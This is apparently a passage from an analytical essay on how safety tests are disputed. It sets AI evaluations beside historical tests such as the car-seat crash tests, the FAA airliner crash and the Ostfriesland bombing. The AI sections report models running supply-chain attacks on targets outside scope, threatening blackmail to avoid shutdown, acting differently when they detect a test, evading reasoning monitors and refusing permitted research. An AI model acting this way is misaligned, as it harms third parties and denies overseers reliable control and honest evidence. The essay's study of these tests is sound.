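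The flexibility is understandable because a fixed test can be out of date within months, but it leaves outsiders with less to check. In its analysis *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the AI governance research organisation GovAI welcomed the company's new risk reports but noted that they still rely largely on self-reporting.

### GPT-6 Astra and the targets it wasn't given

All these rules concern what a model can do. Evaluators also want to know what it will do without being asked, and a harsh test of that is much harder to interpret.

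*Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that AISI ran before Astra's release. The testers gave Astra a hacking exercise with a list of permitted targets, to see whether it would attack someone outside the exercise. Astra's notes recorded a long series of failed attempts, and it appeared to have internet access by accident. The whole situation was simulated, with other language models writing the replies that Astra received from its tools. AISI had turned off OpenAI's cyber classifiers, the filters meant to block this kind of activity.

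Astra sometimes tried to get malicious code into an outside open-source project that the target seemed to depend on, a method known as a supply-chain attack. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra got this far in 29.2% of its runs. Sol did so in only 6.3%, and the older GPT-5.5 never did. AISI tested GPT-5.5 on fewer scenarios. Some runs used up their budget before this stage, so longer runs might have produced higher rates.

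The 29.2% rate comes from scenarios that AISI built to provoke this behaviour. A language model wrote 100 of them, with guidance on what was likely to provoke it, and the testers ran each five times. The figure therefore doesn't show how often Astra would attack strangers in ordinary use.

The test is more reliable as a comparison with Sol, because both models faced the same kind of exercise without classifiers. However, AISI chose ten of the scenarios because Astra had misbehaved most in them during early tests, which biases the comparison against Astra. The bias seems small. Astra attacked in 26 of 50 runs of those ten scenarios. If the overall figures count all 100 scenarios, then without those ten Astra's attack rate is about 27% and Sol's is at most 7%.

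The instructions already listed which parts of the network were in scope. AISI then added just one sentence: "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope." With that sentence, Astra attacked in 4 of 49 runs, compared with 26 of 50 without it. Most of the attacks therefore depended on a gap in the instructions that a human contractor would probably not have tried to exploit. The four remaining attacks are more worrying because they happened after AISI had closed that gap.

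The harness also contributed. In the same ten scenarios, Astra asked for permission to take a specific action in 82% of runs, which neither older model ever did. An automatic reply told it each time to proceed using its best judgement, and in 44% of runs it treated this as approval. A person who read the question might have said no. AISI used the reply because it is standard for models working alone, so the result is a fair warning about leaving Astra unattended but a poor guide to how it behaves when someone answers its questions.

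For the released product, the figure is an estimate of what the other protections have to stop. Souly and colleagues thought the classifiers would probably have blocked much of the behaviour, but they did not run the test with the classifiers on, so the amount is unknown. OpenAI reports that Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in its tests of attempts to jailbreak the model for cyber help, up from 59% for Sol. Those tests measure whether Astra refuses a user who asks for an attack, so they don't show how much the classifiers would block when no user has asked for one, as in AISI's scenarios.

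OpenAI also says that Astra is less likely than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions in its alignment evaluations overall. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* cites a simulation of 54,218 tasks, apparently OpenAI's own, that recorded 34 serious flags for Astra (about one in 1,600 tasks) and 73 for Sol. This ranking is the opposite of the one on hard hacking problems, but both can be right. Astra may behave better than Sol in most work and worse when it is stuck on a hard hacking problem with an apparent way out.

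AISI modelled its scenarios on real events. In July 2026 it ran seven models on two simulated networks, with the classifiers turned off and internet access deliberately left on. Some of the models took unauthorised action against real people and organisations. eSecurity Planet's *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions* reports that OpenAI replied that the conditions "do not reflect ordinary use". Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, found the models' behaviour entirely unsurprising under those conditions.

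OpenAI's point is sound about what paying customers will see. But laboratories and government testers regularly run models with the classifiers off, so these conditions are ordinary use for them. The models also targeted real people in July, however unusual the settings were.

### The blackmail scenario

A year earlier, a fiercer dispute had arisen over a test in which researchers deliberately removed a model's milder options. In May 2025 Anthropic reported on a scenario in which its model Claude Opus 4 could read a fictional company's emails. The emails showed that an employee planned to shut the model down and was having an affair. In some runs the model threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. In a version Anthropic published that June, Opus 4 used blackmail in 96% of runs.

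Aengus Lynch, the study's lead author, described the method to Transformer for its article *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*. If the model chose to email the chief executive, the researchers added a line saying that he was on a plane and out of reach. They kept removing options until the harmful one was the model's best remaining way to protect itself. Lynch denied that this amounted to telling the model what to do, since it could always accept being replaced.

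David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser at the time, objected that it is easy to steer a model towards "a headline-grabbing result". In July 2025 a group of AISI researchers published a more careful critique of research on scheming, meaning a model's secret pursuit of aims that its developers don't share. They said the field relied on anecdotes, lacked hypotheses and control conditions, and exaggerated its interpretations. They compared it to 1970s research in which scientists excited by the idea of talking to apes read too much into chimpanzees' signing. Sacks took the critique as proof that the evaluations were designed to grab headlines.

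The critique does not fully support him. It states that not all of its criticisms apply to every paper, and that its call for better methods comes from taking the risk seriously. It praises one well-known study, led by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, for its strong control condition. Evan Hubinger, who worked on the blackmail study, said that Anthropic had stated prominently that this was a stress test and not normal use. That is a good answer to a charge of concealment. Some headlines wrongly left this out, but the researchers did not write them.

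The missing controls are a more serious problem than the steering. A story that contains an affair, a threat and no other way out strongly suggests that blackmail comes next, and a language model may simply be continuing the story. To separate this from an attempt to avoid shutdown, researchers can keep the affair in the emails and remove the threat of shutdown. If the blackmail stops, the threat was driving it, but if it continues, the rest of the story was enough to produce it. It is reasonable for a test to close off other options, because developers need to know whether a model will accept shutdown when it has no acceptable way left to resist.

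Even a perfectly controlled version wouldn't give the frequency in use, which depends on two numbers:

frequency in use = how often the situation arises × how often the model misbehaves in it

The test estimates how often a model misbehaves in a given situation, but not how often that situation arises. Suppose a model resorts to blackmail in 96% of such situations. If they arise once in a million conversations, there will be about one case of blackmail per million conversations, but if they arise once in a thousand, there will be 960. The experiment doesn't show which figure is closer, and a full estimate would have to add up many other situations. Researchers who revise a scenario until the model misbehaves have also picked an extreme one, so its 96% rate can't be assumed for the others.

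José Orallo, who studies evaluation at the University of Cambridge, told Transformer that safety researchers should ask how likely the behaviour is, what makes it likelier and why it happens. Forecasting the behaviour does require those answers, but a demonstration can come first, because researchers can't measure how often a behaviour occurs until they know to look for it.

### When the test was too weak, or the model noticed it

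Critics also make the opposite complaint, that a test was too weak for its reassuring result to mean much, and sometimes the testers agree. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' knowledge of biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to examine Astra before its release but got four. According to a voluntary standard for outside evaluators, they often need at least 20. SecureBio narrowed its assessment to fit the time it had. A finding of no danger from so short a test tells the developer rather little.

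Clean results have the same weakness as the five shots at the Bradley. If a model never misbehaves in n independent runs, its true rate of misbehaviour could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. So 300 clean runs are compatible with misbehaviour in 1% of cases, which is a lot for a model with millions of users. This calculation also assumes that the runs resemble actual use. Six days after launching Astra, OpenAI added a similar warning to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

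Refusals can further reduce the evidence a test provides. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, by Souly, Kirk and colleagues, tested whether four advanced models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI laboratory. It found no confirmed sabotage. But two of the models, both versions of Claude, frequently refused to take part in the research, and a refusal doesn't show whether the model would have done the work honestly. AISI added in November 2025 that a sophisticated model might commit sabotage only when confident of success, and that AISI's method might not catch this.

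Models also increasingly recognise tests, which worries evaluators most. According to NPR, OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam wrote that developers are losing the ability to evaluate models that believe nobody is watching. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research was less pessimistic, telling NPR that there is now fairly strong evidence that current models aren't gaming their tasks to serve a long-term goal.

A model can behave better or worse when it recognises a test. When Anthropic asked Opus 4 to consider whether the blackmail scenario was real, the model used blackmail in 55.1% of the runs where it concluded that the scenario was real and 6.5% of those where it concluded that it was being tested. On those figures, a model that recognises a test looks safer than it is. The effect may have been the opposite for Astra, which sometimes justified attacking its targets by saying that they were simulated.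 AISI thinks this may explain part of the gap between Astra and Sol.

AISI questioned Astra's explanation. Astra once called a file's digital fingerprint fake, claiming it had 63 characters when it had 64. It also attacked some targets it had earlier described as probably real. Its talk of simulation may have been an excuse for its actions rather than their cause, and AISI says the question is open.

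Anthropic sorted runs by what the model wrote about its situation. This check is useful but imperfect, because the runs in which a model suspects a test may differ in other ways. It also works only if testers can find those suspicions in the model's reasoning. AISI's software missed some of Astra's suspicions because Astra reasons in a different style from earlier models. OpenAI found that models of Astra's class could evade monitors that read their reasoning, at least when instructed to try.

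## Who settles a dispute over a test

Testers sometimes make a safety test harsher than they intended. The US magazine Consumer Reports did this in 2007 with infant car seats, and the dispute ended within days because anyone could check the speed of the test. Few disputes can be settled by a single measurement. In the rest, the outcome depends a lot on who judges the test and how much of it they can see.

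### Car seats at twice the speed

On 4 January 2007 Consumer Reports announced that 10 of 12 infant seats gave poor protection in simulated crashes, according to The Auto Channel's *Consumer Reports Strengthens its Policies* (2007), a press release from the magazine's publisher. US law required the seats to protect a baby in a frontal crash at 30 mph. The magazine wanted to see how they would do at the higher speeds the regulator used to test most new cars, 35 mph from the front and 38 mph from the side. Consumer Reports (2007) said that in one test a dummy flew 30 feet across the laboratory.

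The regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), calculated that the side tests had simulated a blow from a vehicle going more than 70 mph. The Philadelphia Inquirer explained how this happened. In NHTSA's own side test, a barrier moving at 38.5 mph hits a stationary car. If two vehicles of equal weight collide and stay together, they move off at half the speed of the one that was moving, so the struck car reaches only about 19 mph. The magazine's outside laboratory strapped each seat to a sled that stood in for the struck car, and accelerated the sled to about twice that speed. A real car would move that fast only if another car hit it at 70 to 80 mph.

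NHTSA also ran its own version of the side test on 11 of the 12 seats (it couldn't find the twelfth), and all 11 passed. Consumer Reports said it received NHTSA's information on the evening of 16 January and the following morning. It withdrew its report on 18 January, two weeks after publishing it.

The two sides could agree so quickly because they were arguing about the same question, how the seats perform in a 38 mph side crash, and because engineers can work out the right sled speed without knowing which seats failed. NHTSA had a stake in the outcome, since the magazine had implied that the agency's seat standard was too lenient. But Adrian Lund, whose insurance institute runs its own crash tests, explained the error the same way.

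The rerun did not settle the whole dispute. Seven of the 12 seats had also failed the magazine's frontal test. NHTSA had no complaint about how the magazine ran that test, but when the agency recreated it at 35 mph, no seat came off its base. The mistake about side impacts can't explain that difference.

Two outside experts then reviewed what had gone wrong. One had directed vehicle safety research at NHTSA and the other had led Lund's institute. They mainly blamed the magazine's decision to develop the side test without much outside advice. Consumer Reports had long limited its contact with government and industry to protect its independence, so the people most likely to spot the error never saw the plan. The magazine promised to consult experts on major new tests, disclose any use of outside laboratories and look harder at results that didn't fit real-world data.

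### One airliner and several readings of the fire

DeepMind could rerun AlphaZero's chess match under new conditions to answer its critics. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, could not repeat its crash test of 1 December 1984 because it had only one old airliner to crash.

With the test, called the Controlled Impact Demonstration, the FAA and NASA wanted to show that a fuel additive could prevent the fireball that often follows a crash. When a wing tears open, ordinary jet fuel breaks into a fine mist that ignites easily. The additive, FM-9, consists of long molecules that tangle together and hold the fuel in larger drops, which are harder to light. It had inhibited fire in simulated impacts, according to NASA (2009). Jet engines don't run well on the treated fuel, so a device on each engine broke up the long molecules just before the fuel went in, which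 left the fuel past that point unprotected.

A pilot on the ground flew the Boeing 720 by remote control towards a dry lakebed in California, where eight heavy steel cutters were set up to open the wings. In November, the team had loosened some of its written limits for the impact to make the pilot's task easier. The table compares those limits with measurements from the FAA's *Summary Report--Full-Scale Transport Controlled Impact Demonstration Program* (1987) and from the fuel engineers' account.

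| | Plan | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Forward speed | about 150 knots | 149 to 152 knots |
| Rate of descent | about 17 feet per second | 17 to 18 feet per second |
| Roll | within 1° of level | 13° to the left |
| Direction of the nose | within 1° of straight ahead | 13° to the left, and 38° by the time it reached the cutters |
| Point of impact | at most 125 feet short | first engine hit 410 feet short |

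Because the aircraft slid into the cutters partly sideways, one cutter entered the inner right engine and stopped it within one turn. The cutter also cut lines carrying oil, hydraulic fluid and unprotected fuel, and a fire started 0.14 seconds later. Other cutters tore holes in the fuselage and helped sever the right wing, which poured its fuel next to the wrecked engine. Flames covered the outside of the fuselage for about nine seconds and then died down. Burning fuel that had entered through the holes and an open cargo door later burned up through the cabin floor.

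Ten months later about 150 specialists met to discuss the crash, and the FAA's *Proceedings of Fuel Safety Workshop* (1985) shows how differently they interpreted it. FAA engineers said they first thought the additive had failed, but changed their minds after studying the film. No large pool of burning fuel remained once the fireball lifted, and the paint on the fuselage was hardly damaged, which they credited to the additive. Charles Rivers of ICI, the additive's manufacturer, conceded that the crash failed as a demonstration of fire suppression, but said the additive would reduce the fire in a large majority of survivable crashes. Dick Tobiason of the airlines' trade association thought the treated fuel might make ordinary flights less safe. Neither ICI nor the airlines were neutral, because ICI hoped to sell the additive and the airlines would have had to pay for it.

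Nobody crashed a second airliner in the same way with ordinary kerosene, so the FAA had to estimate how bad the fire would have been without the additive.

The aircraft missed its planned attitude by a wide margin, as the additive's supporters could fairly point out, but real crashes are messy too. The FAA and NASA judged this one survivable, as did the *Controlled Impact Demonstration Review* (1985), and the additive was meant to save lives in survivable crashes. The important question was therefore how many such crashes leave a smashed engine beside a torn fuel tank, which a single crash can't show. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that the additive works in 80% of survivable crashes or in only 20%. A single failure is four times as probable in the second case, so the probability of the 80% figure falls from one in two to one in five. This calculation assumes that the crash was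 typical, which was the point in dispute. The FAA planned to check that by going through old accident reports.

The FAA also tried to recreate the fire on the ground. Its engineers mounted a small jet engine in front of an artificial wing, turned it 38° to the left and released fuel into a strong wind. They had intended only to check the airflow, but the engine sucked in some of the fuel and started a severe fire. Nothing like that had happened in the crash, but the FAA still took the fire as support for its explanation, because the treated fuel burned only where it reached the hot area behind the engine. The engineers then pointed the engine straight ahead to see whether the fuel would have behaved as designed without the sideways slide. A fire again burned behind the engine, which seems to count against blaming the slide alone.

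The FAA stopped work on a rule about the fuel. Neal Blake, one of its senior engineers, said that the additive had given too little protection in the crash to justify going ahead. According to Tobiason, the agency also cited unsolved technical and operational problems to Congress. The FAA's head wrote that the fuel was "not practical for day-to-day airline operation in the foreseeable future". Studies for NASA and the FAA had already estimated that the fuel would cost several times what it was worth, and Tobiason put the average number of deaths in fires after US crashes at about 30 a year. The rule might well have failed even if the crash test had gone perfectly. The FAA's researchers still concluded in *Antimisting-fuel research and development for commercial aircraft* that the fuel could give significant protection and that no technical problem looked insurmountable. The crash had not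 ruled out that the fuel could work, but the FAA also needed to know that it would work in daily service at an affordable price.

### A train, a flask and an audience

Less than five months before the airliner crash, British engineers staged a train crash that went exactly as they expected. On 17 July 1984 a train hit a steel flask at 100 mph. The flask was of the kind that carried used nuclear fuel by rail. The train was wrecked, but the flask stayed intact and lost very little pressure, according to IFLScience's *On July 17 1984 millions of people tuned in*. The Central Electricity Generating Board, which ran the power stations in England and Wales, arranged the crash because the public was worried about nuclear transport, Discover reported.

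The environmental group Greenpeace objected that the board had picked the type of flask and the type of locomotive, and that other accidents could be harsher. The objection about the locomotive is serious. Crushing metal uses up energy, so a locomotive that crumples does less damage to whatever it hits. A solid bridge support would crumple much less. The crumpling that made the crash so impressive on television may therefore have helped the flask survive. That doesn't make the flask unsafe, and engineers had other tests to rely on, but viewers who took the crash for the worst possible accident had no way to check whether it was.

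The sociologist Harry Collins compared the two crashes in a 1988 paper, *Public Experiments and Displays of Virtuosity*. He distinguished experiments, whose outcome the investigators don't yet know, from demonstrations, in which experts show an audience something they are already confident about. Demonstrators rehearse, and they remove anything that might cause a failure. This is legitimate in a lecture hall but misleading when the audience believes it is watching an experiment.

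The train crash was a demonstration that many people took for an experiment. *Crash!* (Collins and Pinch, 2009) begins by quoting a defender of the crash, who says that the public didn't want to take the experts' word for it and had asked to see it done. The FAA also called its airliner crash a demonstration and hoped to show what years of smaller tests had led it to expect, but the plane's unplanned slide turned it into an experiment. Engineers learned a good deal from the 350 or so sensors in the structure, seats and dummies, but the crash failed badly as a way to convince the public.

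### When people can't agree that the test worked

Collins had already found a deeper difficulty in a dispute among physicists over gravitational waves, which are tiny ripples in space. Around 1970 the American physicist Joseph Weber reported detecting them with large aluminium cylinders, but other physicists built detectors and found nothing. They could not tell whose detectors worked without knowing whether there were waves to find, and they needed a working detector to learn that.

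In what Collins called the experimenter's regress, people judge a result by whether the test was sound, and judge the test by whether it gave the right result. He says this arises partly because experimental skill is hard to put into words. A scientist who fails to repeat a finding may have refuted it or may have done the work badly, and Collins says in Physics Today's *Questions and answers with Harry Collins* that the argument over which it was can go on forever.

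In practice the dispute usually ends. Weber never gave up, but most physicists considered the matter closed by about 1975. Collins (1981), in *Son of Seven Sexes*, attributes this to a few critics who presented their results forthrightly, although the results were ambiguous in themselves. The physicist Richard Garwin was the first to say in print, without hedging, that Weber was wrong, and others followed.

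Disputes over AI benchmarks can become circular in the same way. When a model scores badly, its developer concludes that the harness is faulty because they are sure the model is better than that, while the benchmark's organisers trust the harness and conclude that the model is weak. Neither side can use the disputed score to prove its case.

Two other sociologists extended the argument from laboratory experiments to the testing of machines. One of them, Trevor Pinch, argued in 1993 that every such test depends on a judgement of similarity. Engineers test a machine in one situation and infer how it will work in another, which is justified only if the two situations are alike in the ways that matter. Since they always differ somehow, a determined critic can always find a difference to object to.

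Donald MacKenzie describes such critics in *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), his history of missile guidance. The United States tested its long-range missiles by firing them from California towards Kwajalein in the Pacific. In a war they would fly north over the Arctic, and gravity varies differently along that route. Sceptics, some of whom preferred bombers, argued that the accuracy measured over the Pacific might not carry over. The missiles' defenders replied that they understood gravity well enough to correct for the difference. Nobody could run the decisive test because it would have been a nuclear war.

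MacKenzie noticed that the engineers who built missile guidance systems knew their weak points and had some doubts about them, as did outsiders committed to another weapon. The most confident people were the managers and officers in between, who used the figures without having produced them. Someone who reads a score in a company's launch announcement is in much the same position as those managers and officers.

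Technical disputes involve more than reputation. One response to the regress is calibration, which means trying the test on cases where everyone already knows the right answer. Weber's critics fed small electrical pulses into the detectors, and their own detectors picked up the pulses better than his did. Weber could still reply that real waves might not resemble the pulses. Calibration therefore still requires a judgement about whether the known cases are similar enough to the real ones, but it gives the two sides a smaller and more definite question to argue about.

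The philosopher Allan Franklin argued in 1994 that Collins had underrated evidence of this kind. Weber also made mistakes that others could find without knowing whether the waves existed. He once reported that his detector and another group's had responded at the same moments, but the two groups' clocks were about four hours apart. His method had found a match between unrelated recordings, which showed that it was unreliable. Physicists detected gravitational waves in 2015, but the waves were far too weak for Weber's cylinders to register.

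Calibrating an AI test means running it on cases that should pass and cases that should fail. A person with the same tools can show that a task is possible by completing it, and giving a model repaired code can reveal whether it reports flaws everywhere. An evaluator looking for a dangerous ability can also train a model to have that ability and hide it, then check whether the test detects it.

Testers can also fix the criteria before anyone knows which side they will favour. The airliner team had set limits for speed, roll and direction, so nobody could deny afterwards that the flight had missed some of them. It would have helped more if the team had also agreed beforehand how to interpret a fire if the aircraft missed its limits. Written criteria can still be wrong. If a plan had told the laboratory to accelerate the car seats to 38 mph, doing so would still have been an error.

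### Two verdicts on one test

Someone still has to apply the criteria, preferably someone who doesn't need the test to succeed. In 1983 Congress created an office in the Pentagon, headed by the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, because the armed services were judging weapons they also wanted to buy. The services still run most of the tests, but for major weapons the director must approve the plan for realistic testing before testing begins and report to the Defense Secretary and Congress before full production.

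The law requires the director to judge separately whether the testing was adequate and whether the results confirm that the weapon is effective and suitable for combat. This weakens the regress, because the director can't dismiss a test merely because its result is unwelcome, or accept a poor test because the weapon hit its target. Approving the plan in advance also helps, because it commits the director to a view of what would be adequate before there are any results.

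On such a form, the magazine's side-impact test would be recorded as inadequate, with no finding about the seats. The airliner crash is harder to classify because it was adequate to show that the additive could fail in a survivable crash, but not how often it would. A report with a single box for "passed" or "failed" could not record that distinction.

A review is also more useful if it comes before the decisions it could influence. The General Accounting Office's careful review of the 1984 interceptor test appeared ten years after the flight, long after those decisions had been made. The Pentagon's office, by contrast, has to report while the decision is still open.

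The office can embarrass a buyer with a critical report, but it cannot stop the purchase. It also depends on political support. Its first director took up the post only in 1985, and in May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered its staff cut by about half.

### Who checks the AI models

AI has no equivalent of this office. Developers test their own models and often invite outside evaluators, mostly small nonprofits, to look at particular dangers. The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) describes such evaluators as crucial to trust in AI. It presents the view of ten members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, including the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union. Governments can also retest a model, as the US Commerce Department did in the dispute over Claude Fable 5.

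An outside evaluator can judge only what the developer lets it see. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) warn in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that evaluators often get limited model access, information and time, which makes their findings less rigorous. The EU's code of practice calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't define the term, so a developer and an evaluator can both claim to follow the code while disagreeing about what it requires.

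Time is the easiest of the three to measure. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the policy research group IAPS, makes a similar complaint about time and access, and says the US government's own testing centre is also affected.

Besides permission to send the model questions, an evaluator may need access to a version without safeguards, the model's private reasoning, or the numbers inside it. Apollo Research (2026) argues that evaluators need to see inside models that can recognise a test and behave better during it. Apollo is an evaluator and would benefit from this access, but its argument is sound, because watching more of a model's behaviour is a poor way to find out whether it behaves well only when tested.

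Developers have strong reasons to control all this, because an unreleased model is a valuable secret and a version without safeguards is dangerous if it leaks. But developers also gain from a reassuring report. Abdu and Jacobs (2026) point out that the companies that build and sell AI play a large part in designing the evaluations, which then serve as marketing and as evidence for or against regulation.

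Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power". They decide whom to invite, and no US or EU law requires them to invite anyone. An evaluator can refuse terms it finds unacceptable, but the model may then go untested by anyone outside the company. Kokotajlo wants laws that require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they must be.

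Evaluators can also depend on AI companies in less obvious ways, even without being paid by them. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, says it takes no payment from AI companies or their staff apart from free use of the companies' products. It also says that this free use and its access to unreleased models give it a reason to stay on good terms with the companies. Some of its staff have close personal relationships with people who work at these companies, and it shares a building with other company employees. METR deserves credit for disclosing all this, but disclosure doesn't remove the incentive.

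Closer access can make the problem worse. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that the consulting firm Accenture would place evaluators inside Anthropic with access much like an employee's. Accenture was already working with a different part of Anthropic to get more businesses to use its AI tools. NPR found that the companies' press releases did not mention the possible conflict of interest.

The AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group, has tried to set minimum terms through a voluntary standard, AEF-1. It includes a checklist on which evaluators report the conditions they worked under and their possible conflicts of interest. For example, they must say whether the developer had organisational or financial control over them and whether any of their staff also worked for the developer or its direct competitors.

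Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that these rules leave large gaps. The employment question covers only people who hold both jobs at the same time. An evaluator who left the company last month, or is waiting for a job offer from it, can truthfully answer no. He writes that one evaluator did so in METR's assessment of Anthropic while discussing a job there. He cites METR's own disclosures of the talks, which the checklist didn't require. The journal PNAS, by comparison, asks authors about competing interests over the previous 48 months. This is his most convincing objection, and the forum could fix the problem by adding one sentence.

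Bak-Coleman reads the rule on competitors correctly, but his evidence of harm is weaker. AEF-1 forbids the company under evaluation from controlling the evaluator, but only requires that a rival's stake in the evaluator be disclosed. His example is Goodfire, which OpenAI chose as an embedded assessor in November 2026. Anthropic had invested in Goodfire the year before, but he acknowledges that it's unclear from the public announcements whether Anthropic has any control over it. Cardiology guideline panels in the United States are stricter about such ties. They let members with a link to a competing product join the discussion, but not vote on the recommendations that link affects.

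Bak-Coleman also objects that AEF-1 can't deal with an evaluator's hope of being invited back, and that it lets donors keep their stakes in AI companies undisclosed. A longer form could reveal the donors' stakes, but it couldn't do much about the hope of another invitation, which any evaluator will have as long as the developer chooses the evaluators. The Pentagon's director doesn't have this incentive, because the director doesn't need an invitation from a missile manufacturer.

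Stricter rules would make it harder to draw on expertise in a field this small. Andrew Freedman, who heads a nonprofit that promotes independent checks on AI, told NPR that there are only a few dozen evaluation organisations in the world. Robin Bloomfield, who has worked on nuclear safety and AI evaluation, said that people with the necessary expertise will probably have had contact with the companies during their careers. Too much distance can also lead to mistakes. Consumer Reports kept its distance from industry and regulators and got the speed of a sled wrong by a factor of two. An evaluator can take advice from a developer's engineers on how the model works and still refuse to let them choose the criteria or edit the conclusions.

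Evaluators can also adopt the Pentagon's two verdicts without waiting for a law. SecureBio came close to doing so when it used the AEF-1 checklist to disclose how few days it had to examine GPT-6 Astra. Readers who see that number beside the findings can judge how much to trust a clean result.

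## Deciding while the result is still disputed

SecureBio had only four days with GPT-6 Astra before OpenAI had to decide whether to release it. Someone usually has to decide before people agree on what a test showed. The dispute is about whether the result is sound, but the decision-maker faces the separate question of whether the decision would change if it weren't.

It makes sense for an agency to ask first whether the dispute affects its decision, because that is often easier to answer than whether the test was valid. If it would take the same step either way, it can act now, before the engineers resolve their disagreement.

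### When a pause is worth its cost

Suppose a developer has to choose between releasing a system and pausing. Let p be the probability that the system is dangerous, L the loss it would cause if it is, and D the cost of the pause. The pause is worth its cost when

p × L > D

This assumes that the pause prevents the whole loss.

In an invented example, L is 100 and D is 20, in any unit. After a worrying test result, the developer sets p at 0.30. The expected loss from releasing is 30, which exceeds D, so the developer should pause. Then a critic shows that the testers gave the system a hint, and the developer lowers p to 0.10, by Bayes' rule or by judgement. The expected loss falls to 10, so the developer should now release instead of pausing.

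If the pause costs 5, the developer should pause whether p is 0.30 or 0.10. Even if the critic is completely right about the hint, the decision is the same. The break-even probability is D/L, which is 0.20 when the pause costs 20 and 0.05 when it costs 5. An objection changes the decision only if it moves p across that figure.

The developer can also rerun the test without the hint. Suppose the rerun is conclusive and costs 2, including the cost of delaying the release until it finishes. At p = 0.10, there is a one-in-ten chance that the rerun confirms the danger and the developer has to pause, so the expected cost is 2 + 0.10 × 20 = 4, compared with 10 for releasing immediately.

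| Probability of danger (p) | Cost of pause (D) | Release now | Pause now | Rerun first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 20 | 30 | 20 | 8 |
| 0.10 | 20 | 10 | 20 | 4 |
| 0.30 | 5 | 30 | 5 | 3.5 |
| 0.10 | 5 | 10 | 5 | 2.5 |

Rerunning the test has the lowest expected loss in every row. It is worth doing even when a pause carries a loss of 5 and the objection can't change the choice between pausing and releasing, because the rerun will probably spare the developer a needless pause.

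Real reruns are slower and less reliable. At p = 0.10 and D = 20, a conclusive rerun is worth at most 8 to the developer. If the test costs 1 and each week of waiting costs another 1, the rerun has to finish within seven weeks to be worth running.

Suppose instead that the rerun still costs 2 but detects a real danger only 80% of the time and raises a false alarm for 10% of safe systems. The expected cost rises from 4 to 7.4, still below 10. With a detection rate of 60% and a false-alarm rate of 30%, an alarm would raise p only to 0.18, below the break-even point of 0.20. The developer should then release the system regardless of the result, so the 2 spent on the rerun would be wasted.

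The decision also depends on whether the developer can stop or undo the harm. If the developer could spot trouble early and withdraw the system after a tenth of the damage, L would be 10 instead of 100, and a pause costing 20 wouldn't be worth it. A gradual release with close monitoring would be better. But a developer can't take back a model's parameters once it has published them, and a company can't undo the theft of its customers' data. In those cases the full L applies, and a pause has the advantage of being reversible.

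A pause often prevents only part of the loss. If a rival will release an equally dangerous system next month, for example, the pause may prevent only half. At p = 0.30, it would then avoid an expected loss of 15 but cost 20.

### The battleship at anchor

In July 1921 American aircraft sank the Ostfriesland, a German battleship that the United States had acquired after the First World War. The Army's airmen and the Navy agreed that bombs had sunk the ship, but they drew very different conclusions.

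Brigadier General Billy Mitchell of the Army Air Service was campaigning for an independent air force and told the public that aircraft could sink battleships and make navies obsolete. The Navy, which had the ships, planned a more modest test. Alfred Johnson, who commanded the Navy's aircraft in the tests and was therefore a party to the dispute, recalls in a later memoir, *The Naval Bombing Experiments Off the Virginia Capes*, that the Navy wanted to learn what each type of bomb did to each type of ship. The planes would start with small bombs and work up to the 2,000-pound bomb, and a board of officers would inspect the damage between attacks. The Army accepted this but asked for at least two hits with the largest bombs, and the Navy agreed.

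The two sides wanted different tests, according to the minutes of the planning conferences that May, *The Naval Bombing Experiments* (1921). Mitchell said his crews wanted to follow up their attacks once they got going. A Navy captain replied that this was fine for destroying a ship, but the Navy wanted to determine the effect of the bombs. At the end of the second conference, Mitchell said everything was satisfactory.

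On 20 July the planes dropped 52 bombs of up to 600 pounds, and 13 hit. According to Johnson (1921), in *The Naval Bombing Experiments*, the hits did little damage, but bombs that exploded in the water beside the ship made her leak, and she settled overnight. Three of five 1,000-pound bombs hit the next morning, again without doing vital damage. Then the Army dropped seven 2,000-pound bombs. None hit, but three exploded close enough to damage the hull extensively, and she rolled over and sank 22 minutes after the first bomb.

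Mitchell had pushed the attack as he had wanted to in May, leaving no time for anyone to board the battleship between the big bombs, and his critics said he had broken the rules. Johnson had told the conference that planes could drop only one large bomb at a time, and another captain had said the Navy wanted to examine the ship after each attack. But the minutes don't define an attack, and Mitchell had said he understood that the Army could use any number of bombs until it had scored at least two hits. Under that interpretation, the rules allowed his seven near misses.

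Mitchell's haste did keep the Navy from testing armour-piercing bombs and long-range gunfire on the ship as planned, because she sank first. The Navy also never learned what a 2,000-pound bomb would do on or below the deck.

The more serious objection was that the conditions made the test easier for the bombers. The Ostfriesland lay at anchor with no crew, defensive fire or fighter cover. A line of destroyers guided the bombers to her in fine summer weather, and they attacked from low altitude. *Billy Mitchell and the Ostfriesland Part 3*, from the naval history blog Naval Gazing, argues that a competent crew could have contained the first day's flooding and would probably have survived the second attack too. Mitchell replied that some conditions had made the test harder. According to the Hampton Roads Naval Museum (2021), he complained that the rules kept him from using all his weapons,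 and he pointed out that a battleship loaded for war would have suffered secondary explosions.

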